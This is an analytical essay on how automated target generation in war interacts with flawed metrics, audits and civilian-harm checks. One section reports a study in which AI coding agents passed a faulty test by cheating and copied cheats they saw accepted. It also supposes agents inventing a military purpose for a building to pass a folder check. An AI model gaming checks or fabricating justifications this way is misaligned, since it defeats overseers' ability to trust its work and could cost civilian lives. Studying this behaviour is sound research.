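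People can notice that a metric has gone wrong and refuse to follow it. Hoecherl argues that automation requires someone to define the metric in advance and leaves fewer people able to question it. The officers who do best under a flawed metric are the most likely to be promoted and the least likely to challenge the metric afterwards. His argument is about organisations in general, and he offers no measurements from targeting cells.

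### When approvals become training data

A target generator needs examples of what its users consider a target. Approved nominations are a convenient source because each already has a file and a label, but approval doesn't prove that the target was genuine.

Suppose reviewers approve all 47,308 names on the longest list above, and engineers then label them as confirmed fighters. The new training data will include 22,068 people wrongly labelled as fighters. If many of them changed phones often, the next version of the software will give more weight to changing phones. Engineers who test the old list against these labels will find it 100 per cent accurate, although its real accuracy is 53 per cent. Measured accuracy rises as reviewers approve more of the software's names, even if they approve them only because they have stopped checking.

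Strikes can have the same effect if officers record everyone they killed as an enemy. Damage assessment could correct the labels only if it establishes who the dead were. *Mistakes in War* (2024) attributes some errors in American counter-terrorism strikes to a system that does little to learn from its mistakes.

Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) studied a similar loop in software that directs police patrols. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, they prove in a mathematical model that the software can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. This happens because officers find crime where they patrol, and the software uses what they find to decide where to send them next. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the loop but cannot remove it.

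The same could happen to an army searching two districts with equal numbers of fighters. If analysts have confirmed 60 in the north and 40 in the south, and commanders send every search to the district with the higher count, the north's count may reach 160 after ten weeks while the south's stays at 40. The north would then appear to have four times as many fighters, although the districts are alike. Ensign and colleagues show that changing what goes into the policing software can stop the loop and let the software learn the true rates, so people who know about the problem can correct it.

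Strikes also change the behaviour that the software measures. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) uses the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Civilians in a bombed city change addresses and borrow phones, which reportedly raised a person's Lavender score. If a war raised everyone's score by one point in the million-person example, an unchanged threshold of 3 would produce the list that a threshold of 2 had produced before, and nearly half the names on it would be wrong.

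*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reviews 27 papers on feedback in automated decisions and distinguishes between loops that affect which people a system samples and loops that affect the model itself. A targeting cell could have both, but it is unclear whether any does, because public accounts of Maven and the Israeli systems do not establish how engineers label wartime data for retraining. Probasco describes a better arrangement in the exercises that shaped Maven. Developers worked in 90-day cycles tied to exercises with practice targets, so the organisers knew what each target was, which an army at war seldom does.

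### AI systems that exploit their tests

In the models so far, people pursue the count and software does only what they set it to do. That assumption is less reliable for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out work with little human direction. Such a system can earn a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could fail the test or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

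Another result is closer to the situation of a targeting cell. Vaid told some agents, who worked alone and had no cheat to copy, that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 30 out of 68 cheated. In a comparison group of agents who worked on teams, had an empty record and were not told this, 4 out of 68 cheated. Learning how the system would judge the work appears to have been enough to make more agents cheat.

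Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always with a rejection beside it, 59 cheated too. Seeing the cheat had shown them how to do it. A warning from an honest agent worked better, particularly if it came before the system had accepted any cheat.

The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So not every capable AI system games the measure, though Vaid notes that another study ranked an earlier Claude model worse than one of OpenAI's.

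These results apply only partly to current target generators. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. *Kill Chain* points out that Maven finds targets mainly with computer vision and by combining sensor data. Such a program has no instructions to break and cannot decide to pad a list, though it can still learn a bad shortcut from bad labels in its training data.

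The findings would matter more if agents assembled target folders. CSIS reports that Maven already includes a tool for building assistants based on language models. If an automatic check accepted a folder only when it stated a military function for the building, an honest agent assessing an ordinary warehouse would have to leave the entry blank and fail the check. Another agent might make up a function from weak evidence, and if other agents could read the accepted folder, Vaid's results suggest that some would copy the method. No public report describes this happening in a military system.

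### The case for automation

The opposing case is that automation removes personal rewards from the steps that software performs. Much of the worst behaviour in Vietnam and Colombia depended on such rewards. A scoring program will not invent 250 bodies to end a radio call or put a guerrilla's boots on a murdered man to earn leave. But the rewards remain for the people who set the threshold and approve the list. The companies that supply the software also have an interest in its reputation, and Crootof notes that military contractors tend not to understate what their products can do.

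Software can also apply one standard to everyone. In the million-person example, if half the analysts in a cell used a threshold of 2 and the other half used 3, each for half the population, together they would list about 20,120 fighters and 11,690 other people. A program that used 2.5 throughout would list slightly more fighters, 20,744, and only 6,023 other people, cutting the errors almost in half. This advantage lasts only while the scores keep meaning the same thing, so a fixed threshold can fail in a war that changes how everyone behaves.

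Programs can also keep records automatically, including the daily thresholds and review times that would help settle the dispute over Gaza, but armed forces may not keep such records or may be unable to use them. Airwars (2026) investigated an American strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An American official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, but a military spokesperson later said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used it.

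The strongest argument for automation is that software can speed up the checking of targets as well as their nomination. According to *Kill Chain*, the school in Minab appeared in Iranian business listings and on Google Maps, while an American intelligence database still classified the building as a military facility. A program that compared targets with public maps and directories could have flagged the school before anyone approved the strike. If each comparison took two seconds, the program could check 13,000 targets in about seven hours, while a person taking ten minutes over each would need more than 2,100 hours.

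The check has to use separate evidence, or it will be as circular as the 1999 review of the Chinese embassy's coordinates. *Kill Chain* cites research on special operations by Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer, who found that staff had more ways to build up a target than to check the quality of that work. Developers can add more ways to check targets, but someone has to ask for them.

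CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, partly because people confirm the labels that the software attaches to objects. This is plausible for identifying a tank, but confirming the label does not establish whether destroying the tank serves the campaign. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, is more sceptical even about identification. She told Democracy Now! that people tend to accept a machine's recommendations, so the distinction between software that advises and weapons that choose their own targets is superficial in practice. The experiments with experts suggest that this is too sweeping, though it may be a fair description of reviewers who have seconds to decide and nothing to gain from rejecting a recommendation.

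### When each side is right

Critics' strongest argument is that automation will produce more bad nominations. If output rises a hundredfold, the error rate has to fall by the same factor to keep the number of mistakes level, so a cell that was wrong 10 per cent of the time would have to be wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time. Defenders can fairly reply that a large war will produce many nominations with or without software, and that the relevant comparison is with exhausted analysts trying to find the same number by hand. If the software is more accurate than those analysts, it reduces the number of mistakes.

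Automation can raise or lower the share of nominations that are inaccurate, depending on how people use the system. The share falls if the software is more accurate than the analysts it replaces, headquarters keeps the threshold steady and checks that scores still mean what they did, and review capacity grows with output. It rises if a unit is allowed to lower the threshold to fill a list, if the same reviewers must handle many times more nominations, or if engineers treat approvals as proof that nominations were correct. None of these conditions concerns relevance, so a force could meet all the favourable ones and still spend its time on accurate nominations that do nothing for the campaign.

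Automation makes the count more influential when superiors reward each extra nomination, because an analyst who stops to think gives up more nominations than before. It makes the count somewhat less influential when superiors ask for a fixed number, or no number, and let analysts use the time saved to validate targets. Buying a target generator doesn't determine which of these happens, and armed forces can also cut staff who work to protect civilians while they expand automation. Crootof reports that the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm after adopting an action plan for this in 2022, and that the department under Pete Hegseth later eliminated the positions. Maven was expanding at the time.

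Those cuts may also have reduced military effectiveness. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. As the rate of civilian harm in special operations missions fell, the share of successful missions rose. These trends count against the assumption that time spent on checking is wasted militarily, though they don't prove that more checking makes missions succeed, because better intelligence could have produced both.

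## Other ways to judge a targeting cell

A headquarters that stops rewarding volume still has to decide which cells are doing well and which need help. It could look at how many nominations reviewers reject, have another team audit a sample, check after each strike whether the target mattered, measure the effect on the enemy, or investigate harm to civilians. Most of these take more work than counting nominations, and people can game all of them.

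### Two cells ranked three ways

Suppose two cells spend a month trying to keep an armoured corps from attacking across a river. Cell A uses software to find fuel tanks of every kind in satellite images, and nominates those that stand well away from houses. Cell B looks for the corps's hidden reserves, some of which are in villages. At the end of the month, a separate team draws 50 approved nominations at random from each cell and re-examines the evidence for each.

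| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominated | 420 | 125 |
| Rejected at validation | 20 (5%) | 25 (20%) |
| Approved | 400 | 100 |
| Correctly identified, out of 50 audited | 48 | 47 |
| Correct and relevant to the objective, out of 50 audited | 5 | 30 |
| Estimated relevant targets among all those approved | 40 | 60 |

Cell A produced more than three times as many targets as cell B. It also had a lower rejection rate, because isolated farm tanks draw far fewer objections than fuel in a village. But B did better in the audit, with an estimated 60 relevant targets to A's 40, and hitting everything on B's list would take a quarter as many air strikes as hitting everything on A's. An audit of accuracy alone would not have shown B's advantage, because both cells nearly always identified the object correctly.

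Because the samples are small, A's true figure could be anywhere from about 17 to 85. The auditors can be confident that B's targets are more relevant on average, but they would have to open more of A's files before concluding that B found a larger total number of relevant targets.

### Rejections and audits

The share of nominations that the validation board rejects is easy to calculate, because the board already records its decisions, but it is hard to interpret. A board that rejects 2 per cent may be dealing with an excellent cell, or it may be spending only 20 seconds on each nomination. If superiors want a low share, a cell can avoid difficult targets, as A did, or sound out board members beforehand and withhold any nominations they dislike. A cell whose superiors want a high share as proof of rigour can submit a few worthless nominations for the board to reject.

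A headquarters could learn more by testing the board. A separate staff would slip 20 files with known faults, such as an out-of-date address, in among the real ones and see how many the board caught. If it caught 18, a low rejection rate on the real files would be reassuring. Someone would have to make sure that none of the 20 reached a strike list.

Auditors should come from outside the cell's chain of command and start from the raw intelligence, because people who start from the cell's own summary may repeat its mistakes. At two hours a file, the 100 files in the example would take 200 hours, or one day's work for the 20 reviewers in the previous section. A cell under audit may tidy its files instead of improving its targets. Its commander can influence the result more easily by deciding what the auditors check. The Israeli check of a sample of Lavender's output, for example, covered only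 "affiliation" with Hamas. Auditors would need to start again whenever the threshold or the software changed.

Random audits are also bad at finding rare but disastrous errors. If one approved target in 1,000 is a school, a sample of 50 has about a 5 per cent chance of including it. To catch such an error, someone or something has to check every file. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software that searches the area around a proposed target for places where civilians may be. It always checks the global No Strike List of protected sites, and commanders choose the radius and any further lists. A unit in a hurry could set a short radius and add no other lists, and even a careful unit would miss a school that wasn't on any of the lists.

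### Checking the reason for a strike

US staffs must already tie a target's function to the commander's objectives. Under a stricter rule, the cell would write down before approval what the strike should change and for how long, and assessment staff would check the statement afterwards. For the fuel depot, the cell might write that the corps will have fuel for no more than four days of attack over the next two weeks. If the corps is still attacking on the fifth day, the statement was wrong and someone should look for buried fuel. A statement such as "degrades enemy logistics" would be useless, because almost no later event could contradict it.

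A prediction takes a few minutes to write, but checking it takes drones, satellites and analysts that the commander would rather use to find new targets, and the answer may come weeks later. Cells would soon learn to write cautious predictions, and a language model could draft 400 plausible ones in a morning. A prediction may also come true for reasons unrelated to the strike, for example because the corps never meant to attack that month. If there are similar depots that nobody struck, comparing them with the struck ones would help show whether the strikes made a difference.

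Measures of effectiveness concern the enemy instead of the individual target. In *Goodhart's Law*, a paper from the American research organisation CNA on the manipulation of measures in defence analysis, Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues (2022) recommend using them in place of measures of performance wherever practicable. They argue that measures of effectiveness are harder to obtain but also harder to manipulate.

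The people in a cell probably cannot easily alter how many enemy brigades have fuel, but their leaders have more room to alter the estimate. In 1967 the American command in Saigon dropped the militia from its estimate of enemy strength, which made the crossover point appear closer without any fighting. An intelligence agency that does not answer to the commander should therefore make the estimate. Even an honest estimate describes the whole campaign, so it cannot show how much of a fuel shortage one cell caused.

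### CNA's remedies and the lethality paradox

Several of CNA's other recommendations would suit a targeting cell. Stumborg and colleagues want analysts to use data that did not come from the organisation under review, and to collect it secretly or after the activity is over. They suggest changing the measures at random and measuring all the relevant characteristics of a system instead of a few. Before adopting a measure, analysts should test it in a war game or have a red team, a group that plays the opponent, look for ways to cheat. They should also help their customers agree on definitions that are hard to manipulate. In targeting, a fixed rule on whether a depot is one target or eleven would remove the easiest way of raising the count.

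The broader advice to organisations is to return to direct measurement in the field, as the early operational researchers did, and to answer the questions that matter instead of the ones they happen to have data for. They should also train analysts to recognise Goodhart's law and to look for it when reviewing each other's work.

Some of these remedies conflict. A headquarters that changes its measures at random will struggle to compare one month with the next. One that measures everything may end up with more figures than it can use, as the command in Saigon did. Stumborg and colleagues concede that their remedies add to the load on managers who are already short of money and time. Because the damage from skipping the remedies comes later and may go unnoticed, Stumborg and colleagues propose building them into a step that staff must complete anyway, such as peer review. For a targeting cell,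 the obvious steps are the validation board and the assessment after a strike.

Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about measuring lethality, a force's capacity to kill and destroy. In *The lethality paradox*, they argue that armed forces need to measure it, but that doing so could defeat its own purpose. Personnel may learn to meet the standard instead of acquiring the skill it is supposed to represent. A unit graded on hits at a firing range, for example, will practise for that range. The paradox also goes beyond Goodhart's law, because measuring can make a force more vulnerable in operations. The abstract gives no example of this, but an enemy who learned how a force scored its units would know what they practised and what they neglected.

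Their argument is conceptual and they propose solutions, so it is better read as a warning about how measures are designed than as a reason to stop measuring. It also raises a problem with secrecy, because hiding the criteria makes them harder for the cell and the enemy to exploit but also keeps outsiders from finding out whether they are any good.

### Finding out who died

A civilian harm assessment establishes whether a strike killed or injured civilians, and ideally why. It needs investigators from outside the cell who can draw on witnesses, hospitals and independent groups as well as imagery. A single case may take months. The figures include only the harm that investigators find, so the easiest way to improve them is to investigate less.

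Civilian death totals also depend on which deaths officials include. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the official total for 2025 left out everyone killed in airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Airwars had recorded more than 200 civilian deaths from that year's American campaign in Yemen alone. The Pentagon and Airwars may apply different standards of evidence, but *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) also finds that the military has not accounted for dozens of victims. Even a low total doesn't prove that a cell chose useful targets. Cell A, with its remote farm tanks, would probably have a lower total than cell B.

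Larry Lewis, the former government adviser whom Newsweek interviewed in November 2026, nevertheless thinks the decisive question is whether anyone checks the result of a strike afterwards. He has a point, because everyone who reviews a file may wrongly assume that a building beside a naval base belongs to the base. Investigating the strike can correct that mistake, whereas a third or fourth review of the same file will not.

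But checking afterwards comes too late for the people in the building. It protects only those near later targets, and only if someone then corrects the database, the software or the procedure. A force that strikes 1,000 targets on the first day of a war can apply hardly any lessons in time, so earlier checks matter more than Lewis's emphasis suggests.

Investigators also need to know what the software did. After the 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a military spokesperson cited a comprehensive internal investigation and told Airwars there was no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting. But the military had also said it had no way of knowing whether specific strikes used AI, so the spokesperson's statement is weak evidence that this one didn't.

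Lewis also complains that armed forces seldom ask for features in AI tools that would prevent civilian harm. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) wrote that the debate about AI in war had mainly concerned how to keep it from being indiscriminate, and asked how armed forces could use it to protect civilians. The radius search shows that developers can build such features. An article in Just Security proposes giving civilian protection its own purchasing criteria and performance metrics, and using AI to help keep no-strike lists current. The metrics would need care, because a program judged by how many warnings it issued could flag every building in a city, and officers would learn to ignore it.

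### What happened to the Pentagon's programme

The United States had begun to build much of this. In August 2022, the Pentagon adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan. It called for more thorough planning before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians were (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). The programme placed staff inside the major regional commands.

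In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders about cutting the civilian-protection programme. According to Rose and Allam's ProPublica report, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), he expected them to agree that such work was "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". They all opposed the cut, but he went ahead. In April 2025 Wes Bryant, who had until recently been chief of civilian harm assessments at the programme's Center of Excellence, told The Intercept (2025) that there was an "overt and ongoing effort" to close the center and remove the programme from all the commands.

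The Pentagon's inspector general confirmed much of this in May 2026. The Intercept (2026) quotes the finding that parts of the department had ended funding for the programme's data platform, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of its staff. The inspector general also found that the Pentagon was violating its own policy and federal law on reducing civilian casualties, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*. In July, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the department had scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The assistant can't recover records that nobody kept, though it might help clear a backlog.

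Rose and Allam write that by August the military had killed hundreds of noncombatants since gutting the programme, and that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm. That is plausible, but the administration had also let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force and widened the categories of targets, so nobody can say how many deaths the cuts caused. The commanders' answer to Hegseth is more useful for judging whether such checks are practical, because the programme could have slowed down their operations.

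The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon has also sharply curtailed department-wide testing of major weapons systems, making it harder to be sure that AI tools work as promised. Because companies own many of these systems, the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor them. According to The Nation, Hegseth's AI memo of 9 January 2026 put speed first and gave no real guidance on making sure that forces follow the laws of war.

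Some members of Congress want tighter rules. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons, to cover mission planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that lawmakers are worried about AI that generates target lists, and quotes an analyst who calls the proposal a "big change". Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, survey the efforts in Congress and find that important gaps remain. Even with limits on the software, superiors could still judge a cell by its output.

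### A number for the commander

A commander in a large war could fairly object that none of this helps decide tonight which cell should get ten spare analysts, when there may be hundreds of targets a day and the enemy is moving. The number of nominations is ready by evening and everyone understands it, while a page of balanced indicators may be no easier to act on than the statistics in Saigon were.

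An audit can also produce a simple number. If auditors reopen seven or eight of a cell's approved files every day, they will have examined about 50 in a week, and they can tell the commander each evening, for example, that 30 of the last 50 held up. At two hours a file, this takes about 15 hours a day, which two reviewers could manage. In a staff of 20, that is a tenth of the time available for review, so some nominations would have to wait.

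The objection is stronger in the first days of a war, when auditors have hardly started and nobody knows what the strikes have done. The count of nominations is useful then because it shows how much work a cell can handle, and a commander can use it to assign analysts without also using it to decide promotions. The commander would need to use the audited share with the same restraint, because a cell that nominated only ten obvious depots could score 100 per cent while ignoring the buried fuel. The commander would therefore also have to ask how many relevant targets each cell had found.
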